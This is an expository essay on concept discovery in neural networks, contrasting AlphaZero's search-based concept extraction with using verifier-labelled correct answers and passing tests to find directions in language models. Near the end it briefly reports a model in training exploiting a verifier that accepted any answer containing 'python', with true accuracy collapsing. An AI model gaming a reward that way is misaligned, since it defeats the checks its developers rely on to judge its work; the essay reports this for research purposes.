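# Using correct answers and passing tests to find concepts inside language models

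## How concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

Concept discovery is a part of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It aims to find knowledge in a network that nobody labelled in advance and, where possible, to teach it to people. One of the few complete examples comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games, and reached a superhuman level. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They derived new chess concepts from the differences, and four grandmasters who studied examples of those concepts got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

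Language models now solve hard mathematical problems and write working software, so we might hope to learn from them in the same way. A language model has no built-in search through alternatives, so it doesn't produce a set of preferred and rejected sequences, but it does produce answers that a computer can check. Whether correct answers can serve the same purpose as AlphaZero's preferred play depends on what the labels in the chess work were, and on how much of its success came from those labels rather than from the heavy filtering that followed.

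### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers and passes on new ones. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one piece of input is called an activation. AlphaZero computes one activation per layer for each chess position, while a language model computes one per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. In the two AlphaZero layers that yielded the new concepts, d is 16,384.

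Single neurons, the units that compute the individual numbers in an activation, often respond to several kinds of feature, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Many researchers therefore look for directions instead of reading an activation one number at a time. A direction is a vector v in the same space as the activations. The dot product v · z multiplies v and an activation z entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a measure of how far z lies along v. If a property of the input varies along v, inputs with more of the property have a higher dot product. A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. This approach assumes that concepts lie along straight directions. Schut and colleagues call the assumption strong, and defend it by citing the range of networks in which linear methods have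 worked.

When the property is known, the usual tool for finding its direction is a probe. Researchers collect activations, label each one by whether the property is present, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

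The standard score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct solutions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect solutions scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks the correct solution higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

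Probes need a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation z into a list of coefficients a, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Da, where b is a constant vector and each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

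‖z − b − Da‖² + λ Ω(a)

in which the first term penalises errors of reconstruction, Ω penalises coefficients that are not sparse, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term refers to meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that recovering any particular structure is a separate matter from doing well on this objective. Where the target is already known, they recommend comparing the features with an ordinary probe on the raw activations. In one of the comparisons they review, a better-built baseline of that kind reduced the apparent advantage of the autoencoder's features. The dictionary is more useful for exploration, since it supplies a stock of candidate directions that a researcher can search for ones that differ between two groups of activations.

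### How a language model writes a solution

A language model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability distribution over the next token from a fixed vocabulary. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) uses this standard formulation. To sample a solution, a program feeds in the problem, draws one token at random according to the distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating until the model produces an end marker. Because each draw is random, the same problem can yield many different solutions. One may open with a substitution that works and another with one that doesn't help, and the model can continue from either.

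This procedure never compares one continuation with another, but a network can evidently hold a great deal of chess knowledge without searching. The related-work section of *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a chess network with 270 million parameters, built on the transformer design that language models use. It plays without any explicit search at a rating of about 2750, the level of a strong grandmaster. Without search, however, researchers have no record of the alternatives that were considered and rejected, and Schut and colleagues built their method on that record.

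### The search tree and where the labels came from

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the expected result of the game. The search builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every position, chooses a move that combines a low visit count, a high probability and a high value. A move's visit count is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and its value is the average of the network's value estimates for the positions those simulations reached. Moves whose values stay high are therefore visited more often, and the program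 plays according to the visit counts at the root. The search is selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, and lost none of the 100 games in their match.

A rollout is one path down this tree. For each starting position, Schut and colleagues compared the rollout AlphaZero chose with a subpar rollout from the same tree. In the chosen rollout, the player makes the move with the highest estimated value at every turn. The subpar rollout had a lower value estimate or fewer visits.

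The labels "preferred" and "subpar" thus came from search statistics, not from the results of games. Both lines stop after a limited number of moves, and neither had to reach checkmate to be labelled. AlphaZero had learned from game results earlier, during training. At the end of each game of self-play, the training procedure scored the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. It adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its value estimates and that score, and to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search had produced. A value estimate therefore summarises what the network learned from a very large number of finished games, and the search refines it by looking ahead.

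The chess labels came from comparing two continuations of the same position, using an evaluation that already averaged over much experience. With language models, the available label usually records only whether one finished attempt succeeded.

### From two rollouts to a vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept is useful for solving a task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, with no irrelevant information. They make the definition testable by requiring that a concept be teachable, so that another agent, human or machine, can learn it and then solve new problems.

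The researchers were looking for concepts that motivate a plan, and such concepts show up over a sequence of positions. The search might favour one rollout over another for three reasons. The preferred line may increase the presence of some concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces. It may avoid something that the other line allows, such as the loss of a piece. Or the choice may be arbitrary because the two lines are about equally good. Pairs of the last kind are uninformative, so the researchers discarded pairs with similar values and visit counts.

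For the remaining pairs, write z⁺ₜ for the activation at depth t of the preferred rollout, z⁻ₜ for the activation at the same depth of the subpar one, and T for the length of the rollouts. The concept vector v is the solution of

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every depth t ≤ T

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. The method seeks a minimal concept by minimising this norm, which pushes most entries to exactly zero. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed, so the subpar line has the higher dot product with v. If the concept concerns only the side carrying out the plan, the constraints apply at every second depth.

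For example, suppose the activations have three entries, and the preferred line's activations exceed the subpar line's by (0.4, −0.1, 0) at the first depth and by (0.5, 0.3, 0) at the second. A vector with positive weight on only the first entry satisfies both inequalities, while one with positive weight on only the second fails at the first depth. A vector that uses both entries may also pass, but it includes unnecessary weight. The problem as stated also admits the zero vector, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest norm, so a working implementation must also require a positive margin or fix the scale of v.

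One pair of rollouts gives only T inequalities, while v has thousands of entries, so very many vectors satisfy them. To narrow these down, Schut and colleagues added more subpar rollouts that leave the preferred line later, after one move, after two moves and so on. They stopped branching early enough that each subpar rollout kept a reasonable length. Each branching point adds constraints on the same v. These were meant to reduce noise and make v less likely to mix several concepts.

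Schut and colleagues also had to choose which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span, separately for positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which is in the part that computes move probabilities, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. At the input, the ranks were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games. AlphaZero's games therefore seem to produce some kinds of activations that human games do not, and the search for new concepts concentrated on layers 19 and 23. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that rank is a loose proxy for the number of concepts.

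### Why most of the vectors had to go

A vector may separate a good line from a bad one without capturing anything of interest. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) shows this problem with a method that does not use activations. Press and Golubev gave language models some positions that follow a strong move and some that follow a weaker one, and asked for a motif, a short program that returns "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. One motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", divided the two groups correctly but had almost nothing to do with why one side stood better. To expose such motifs, Press and Golubev tested them on nearby negatives, positions that share their early moves with a good line but then depart from it through a mistake. They scored each motif by its lowest accuracy across unseen good positions, unseen bad positions and nearby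 negatives. Under direct prompting, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%. The averages rose to 29.6% and 20.5% when the models first built up a stock of motifs, each of which had to occur more often in winning than in losing positions across a set of 200,000.

Schut and colleagues used three filters to address the same difficulty. For the first, they took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the points against the weaker one. They kept only positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero probably learned the knowledge that decides these positions late in training, so this filter excludes most basic concepts.

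The second filter is teachability. For each candidate vector v, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred and subpar rollouts satisfy the same inequalities for v. They needed a student that could play chess but had not learned the concept, so they took the latest earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes by adjusting its move probabilities towards the teacher's, then measured how often the two agreed on prototypes left out of its training. They also trained a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

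In the results that Schut and colleagues plot, students learned a concept faster from its own prototypes than from random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so part of their value must come from being good lessons in general, regardless of the concept they share. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% rule for choosing the student.

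The third filter tested for novelty. The researchers computed one set of basis vectors from the activations of AlphaZero's games and another from those of human games. Basis vectors are directions whose combinations reproduce the activations. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k vectors of either set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's basis gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of a thousand candidate vectors, about 24 pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 pass both filters.

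The search labels were good by the standards of the field, since they compared lines from the same position and left out near-ties. Even so, more than 98% of the vectors they produced failed the later tests. Testing the candidate vectors on the student network mostly determined which ones counted as concepts. A version of the method for language models that used right and wrong answers as labels would need a counterpart to that student as much as it needs the labels.

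### The study with grandmasters

The last test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. Each first solved puzzles built from prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

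| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the number of puzzles solved rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a mean gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin.

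One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance justifies this apparent waste of time several moves later, when White gives up the queen for lesser pieces. Black's king is then exposed and White stands better, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

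The study provides less certain evidence that people learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and each grandmaster worked on a different set of concepts. The players may also have learned a more general habit of looking for odd, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues think grandmasters are less open to such priming than weaker players, but they do not rule it out. A comparison group of players who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The study used such a control only for the student network.

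The concepts are also hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres of the pieces across the whole board, and concede that it is not immediately clear what the examples of another have in common. They relied on prototypes instead. Hewitt and colleagues, including Been Kim, who also co-wrote the chess study, later tried a more direct method in language models. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary, train only that word's representation on responses that display a concept, and then ask the model what the word means. When they trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, Google's small model Gemma-3-4B-IT gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking the same model for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The method can name a concept, but it needs existing examples, which AlphaZero's search supplied in the chess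 study.

The method is also limited by its assumptions, since it looks only for sparse, linear vectors and for a single concept behind each plan, when a plan may well combine several. It covered only standard chess, which may matter. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that the search-free network with the 2750 rating falls towards amateur level on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Strong play in familiar positions can evidently rest on knowledge that does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Outside researchers cannot easily check whether AlphaZero's concepts carry over, because Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from the grandmaster study but could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used, which are proprietary.

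## What a correct answer or a passing test shows about the reasoning

AlphaZero's search supplied the labels in the chess study. For language models, researchers usually use a verifier instead, a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier's result for the whole attempt is the outcome label, and researchers attach it to the activations the model computed during that attempt. The text the model writes during the attempt is its trace. There are three main kinds of verifier in use, and each checks something different.

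Answer matching compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A program extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, converts it to a standard form with a library called Math-Verify, and compares the result with the reference character by character. If the two differ, the program uses the library's test for equivalence. Because the program ignores the reasoning, a match shows only that the final answer is right, provided the reference is right.

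A test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program behaves correctly on those inputs.

A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It is the only one of the three that examines individual steps, but they are the steps of the formal proof the model submits, which may look very different from the trace in which the model worked it out.

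### How an outcome differs from a search preference

The value estimates and move probabilities that guide AlphaZero's search come from the network's activations. Whatever made AlphaZero prefer a line must therefore be present in the activations somewhere in the search tree, even if AlphaZero misjudged the position.

An outcome label comes from outside the model, so it is better evidence of success than the model's own preference. But the activations may not reflect why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Sampling is random, so an attempt can fail because of one unlucky draw or succeed because of a lucky guess.

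Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out another difference between games and written reasoning. In Go and chess, every action is valid once the simulator enforces the rules, but a language model can write a false step and still arrive at the right answer.

### Four attempts at one problem

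One way to count the positive integers below 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 is inclusion–exclusion, which adds the sizes of overlapping groups and then subtracts the overlap, because the sum counts it twice. Of the 99 integers, 49 are divisible by 2, 19 by 5 and 9 by both. So 49 + 19 − 9 = 59 are divisible by at least one of the two, which leaves 40 divisible by neither.

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for inclusion–exclusion, and a model makes four attempts at this problem.

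| Attempt | Working | Answer | Outcome label | Inclusion–exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound inclusion–exclusion | 49 + 19 − 9 = 59, and 99 − 59 = 40 | 40 | Correct | Present |
| Subtraction slip | 49 + 19 − 9 = 58, and 99 − 58 = 41 | 41 | Incorrect | Present |
| Last digits | The number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which gives four in each of ten blocks of ten | 40 | Correct | Absent |
| Forgotten overlap | 99 − 49 − 19 = 31, without adding back the 9 multiples of 10 | 31 | Incorrect | Absent |

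One of the two correct attempts uses inclusion–exclusion, and so does one of the two incorrect ones. The label matches the presence of the concept only in the sound attempt and the one that forgets the overlap. In this set, knowing whether an attempt succeeded therefore doesn't help predict whether it used the concept, and a perfect detector of inclusion–exclusion would predict success no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

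A real sample would rarely be so evenly balanced. If the model often fails to account for the overlap but rarely makes arithmetic errors, inclusion–exclusion will be more common among the correct attempts. Contrasting correct and incorrect attempts would then pick up some of the concept, mixed with anything else that correlates with success on this problem.

In the last-digit attempt, the model reached the correct answer by valid reasoning, but without using the concept the researcher was looking for. The attempt's label is right, so a better verifier would not change it.

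### Correct answers with invalid traces

A model could also reach 40 by a bad argument. It might reason that half of the 99 numbers are odd and four fifths of those are not multiples of 5, work out 99 × ½ × ⅘ = 39.6, and round up. An answer match would accept this attempt along with the sound ones.

To measure how often this happens, researchers have to check the reasoning separately from the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a benchmark of synthetic grade-school problems. A program generates each problem from a known network of quantities, so another program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces and problems of up to 15 operations. They tested the models on 4,096 problems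 at each of several lengths, including some longer than any in training.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 352 of the 750 invalid traces did not parse. Another 377 looked fine but used the wrong quantity in at least one step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a trace that uses the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands still gets the right value. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error.

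These percentages probably do not carry over to large models. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answers zero is right about 15% of the time. This makes it easier to get the right answer by luck than in most mathematics. The check also does not cover which operation combines the quantities, so a trace can count as valid and still end in a wrong answer. The trend is more informative than the percentages themselves. Within the range the models trained on, a correct answer nearly always came with a valid trace, but this happened less often as the problems got longer.

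Wen and colleagues found something similar in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. They compared it with a version trained further by rewarding correct answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model caught up with the trained one when both had enough attempts and a single correct answer counted as solving the problem. When they also required another model to judge the reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

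This is a problem for concept discovery because the interesting concepts should matter most on hard problems. The chess study used a filter to remove basic concepts. The equivalent for a language model would be to keep only problems near the limit of its ability, where a correct answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning.

Other studies use a model to judge the reasoning, so their figures depend on the judge's accuracy. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* covers ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and another scored its understanding from the trace alone. The answer and the score disagreed in 38% of the 480 evaluations, a figure that includes both correct answers from flawed reasoning and incorrect answers despite sound understanding. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026),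 a model audited 105 chains of reasoning and rejected 34, of which 25 ended in the right answer. Some of those 25 may have been sound, because the auditor saw only a shortened version of each chain and no person checked its verdicts.

An invalid trace does not prove that the model failed to reason, because it may reason in its activations without writing the steps down. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%. Most of these successes were on short problems, and at 15 operations the scores were only 20% and 25%. A researcher who studies activations might therefore find sound reasoning behind a nonsensical trace, but could not tell it from a lucky guess using the outcome label alone.

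### Programs that pass their tests

Wen and colleagues consider code much harder to guess than a short numerical answer, since the program has to run and produce the right results. But an incomplete program can still pass a test suite.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch for each issue, and 85.0% of the patches passed every hidden test. An auditing model then tried to write new tests that the patch would fail and the project's own fix would pass. Only 58.2% of the 500 patches passed both the original tests and the audit. The audit therefore overturned about 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the difference between 85.0% and 58.2%, which is a share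 of all 500 issues.

Some of those 134 patches may be acceptable, because the audit treats the project's fix as the standard, and a patch can depart from it on an input that the issue never mentioned. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, including an earlier case which suggests that stricter tests can reject correct programs. In that case, 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original tests of the MBPP benchmark but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. However, an audit only searches for failures, so the patches that survived it may still contain errors.

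For concept discovery, a partly correct patch is harder to interpret than a guessed number. The model may well have identified the bug but missed one case. Its activations could then contain the concept the researcher wants, which would make the "passed" label useful even though the patch is wrong. The later work on directions built from programs has to deal with this ambiguity.

### Correct work that a verifier rejects

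Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject, including "f(x)=2x" where the reference has extra spaces, and an interval ending in "∞" where the reference has "+∞". Gupta and Joshi report that, on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

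The checker's settings strongly affect which answers are marked correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of four configurations of widely used checkers, tested on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of these answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two research groups using different configurations could therefore label the same traces quite differently.

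The reference answer can also be wrong, and then the verifier rejects correct work and accepts answers that contain the same mistake. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by Epoch AI, a research group, of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The review found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12.

A trace may also stop before it reaches an answer, because researchers limit how many tokens a model can write. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long runs of identical items. Sixteen reasoning configurations reached the output limit. When Dai and Fan quadrupled the limit, the longest run that these configurations could usually count correctly rose by a median of a dozen items. Answer matching would have marked the unfinished attempts incorrect, although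 some only needed more tokens.

Truncation can produce the opposite error when the verifier is a language model. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model reviewed another's solutions to math problems. In the first run, a service limit cut off the reviews for 29% of the problems. The service returned empty text, which the software counted as approval. The researchers noticed and repeated every review with shorter inputs.

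### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker would reject the argument that rounds 39.6 up to 40. Lean, a widely used proof language, relies on a small trusted program called the kernel to check every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the Lean community also recommends running several independently written checkers, because two of them are unlikely to share a bug. That precaution became more important in 2026, when AI models helped expose several bugs in the kernel and in other checkers. Still, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several results without one had.

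Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when all three numbers are 0. Nobody could prove that version, but a badly written statement may also be true and much easier to prove than the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

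In software, writing a correct specification is harder than writing code that meets it. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write formal specifications for the SWE-bench issues, and only 56% of the specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of the failures left out part of the behaviour the issue required. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, 94% to 96% of the patches passed the hidden tests, and nearly all of those also passed formal verification.

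The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a proof checker can establish when the formal statement is sound. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

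Few proofs have been checked more thoroughly, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument. He deliberately let the proof grow long and expected most of it to be unnecessary, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to extract and reconstruct the ideas.

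A proof checker doesn't distinguish the line that contains the decisive idea from a line of routine algebra, because it checks only whether each line follows from what came before. A valid proof may be full of irrelevant detail and no help with other problems, so it doesn't necessarily isolate a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense.

Likewise, in the counting problem, Lean would accept a proof that goes through the 99 integers one by one and counts the 40 that qualify, without inclusion–exclusion or any other idea worth teaching. If the model had to formalize each of the four attempts step by step, Lean would accept the sound inclusion–exclusion and the last-digit count and reject the other two, which would give the attempts the same labels as matching their answers did.

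### How label errors change a direction

The effect of these errors depends less on how many there are than on what the mislabelled traces have in common. The simplest way to obtain a direction is to take the average activation of the correct traces and subtract the average activation of the incorrect ones. Suppose a verifier never accepts an incorrect trace but rejects some correct ones. Let a be the average activation of the correct traces it accepts, r the average of the correct traces it rejects, and w the average of the truly incorrect traces. If a fraction q of the traces labelled "incorrect" are really correct, the direction is

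a − [(1 − q)w + qr] = (1 − q)(a − w) + q(a − r)

If the verifier rejects correct traces at random, the accepted and rejected correct traces have the same average apart from sampling noise, so a − r is close to zero. The direction then points the same way as before but is shorter by a factor of 1 − q. This makes it harder to detect among noisy activations, but collecting more traces compensates.

If the verifier rejects correct traces for a systematic reason, such as unusual notation, a − r does not vanish. In this example, it points from unusual notation towards ordinary notation, and using more traces only makes the estimate of it more precise.

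For example, suppose activations have two entries, the first depending on whether the reasoning is sound and the second on the notation. Suppose also that the accepted correct traces average (1, 0), the rejected correct traces (1, 1) and the incorrect traces (0, 0), and that q is 0.2. The direction is then (0.8, −0.2), so it mainly reflects the reasoning. If notation affected the activations five times as much, the rejected correct traces would average (1, 5) and the direction would be (0.8, −1). The direction would then mostly detect notation, although 80% of the traces labelled "incorrect" were incorrect.

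Wrong acceptances work in the same way, as do correct answers that a model reaches without the concept. If the target is inclusion–exclusion, solutions that count by last digit are correct but don't use it. Because these solutions share a method, they pull the direction towards last-digit counting.

Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern in training, where developers use the verifier's verdicts as rewards. In one study they review, a model learned nearly as well when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, reaching 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark instead of 75.9%. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. This kind of error should affect directions less, because a model in training can learn to produce the word more often, while a researcher usually computes a direction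 from a fixed set of traces.

Random errors are harmless only when the method averages over many traces. The chess method required the vector to satisfy every inequality, so one reversed label would impose a set of false constraints on it. A version for language models would have to let the vector violate some inequalities.

Most documented errors are systematic. Answer matching rejects particular notations, and output limits cut off long traces, so a direction built from those labels may partly measure length. Errors can also depend on difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that uses no reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A researcher can estimate the effect of such errors by rechecking a sample of rejected traces by hand. The traces that turn out to be correct give an estimate of r, and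 a − r then shows how much of the direction comes from the verifier.

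## Building a contrast from outcome labels

After a verifier has labelled a set of traces as correct or incorrect, a researcher still has to turn their activations into a direction. One method is to subtract the average activation of the incorrect traces from that of the correct ones. Other methods can give quite different directions from the same labels, because each method keeps some of the differences between the two groups and discards others. The researcher also has to choose which traces to compare. If the correct and incorrect traces come from different questions, the direction will partly reflect whatever makes some questions easier than others.

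### Means, principal components and probes

Write z⁺ for the activation of a correct attempt and z⁻ for that of an incorrect one. The difference of class means is

v = mean(z⁺) − mean(z⁻)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that when the examples come in pairs, the mean difference is the vector v that minimises the average of ‖z⁺ − z⁻ − v‖², and in this sense is the best single vector for moving incorrect activations onto their correct partners. They also tested it by steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. When they steered a Llama chat model towards refusing requests, it chose the refusing option in 90% of multiple-choice questions with the mean difference, 80% with a probe's weights and 64% with a principal component. The two texts in each pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, so few other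 differences could affect the average. But two solutions to a mathematical problem can differ in many ways, and the mean difference mixes together every property that differs systematically between the two groups, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

A principal component can miss correctness even when the mean difference finds it. For each pair k, let δₖ = z⁺ₖ − z⁻ₖ. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v · δₖ. It isolates correctness if correctness causes most of that variation, but misses it altogether if something else varies more. Suppose each correct attempt differs from its partner by +1 on an entry for the concept, and by +2 or −2, equally often, on an entry for length. The mean difference is (1, 0) because the length differences cancel, but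 the first principal component is (0, 1), which captures only length.

Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which can remove the direction the researcher wants. If the differences δₖ have mean m and covariance matrix C, the average of δₖδₖᵀ is mmᵀ + C, and subtracting the mean leaves only C. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, C would be zero and that vector would be lost. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software package for steering, includes a version that avoids this. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves δₖ/2 and −δₖ/2. These average to zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change them, and mmᵀ remains. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the package flips it if the correct examples score lower on average.

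A logistic probe estimates the probability that an attempt is correct as

p = σ(w · z + b)

where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to make the labels as likely as possible, and w serves as the direction. It is good at predicting the label, but it may point away from the concept, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to an activation and unusual notation adds (1, 1), and that notation varies a lot but has no connection with correctness. The mean difference is then a multiple of (1, 0). A probe does better with weights of (1, −1), because their dot product with (1, 1) is zero and notation no longer affects the score. Those weights lie 45 degrees away from the concept. Marks and Tegmark get a similar correction without training a probe by computing Σ⁻¹v, where v is the mean difference and Σ is the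 covariance matrix of the activations within each class.

This correction helps only with features that are unrelated to the label. If difficulty helps predict the label, a probe will use it. A probe may also give the concept little weight if another feature predicts the label just as well.

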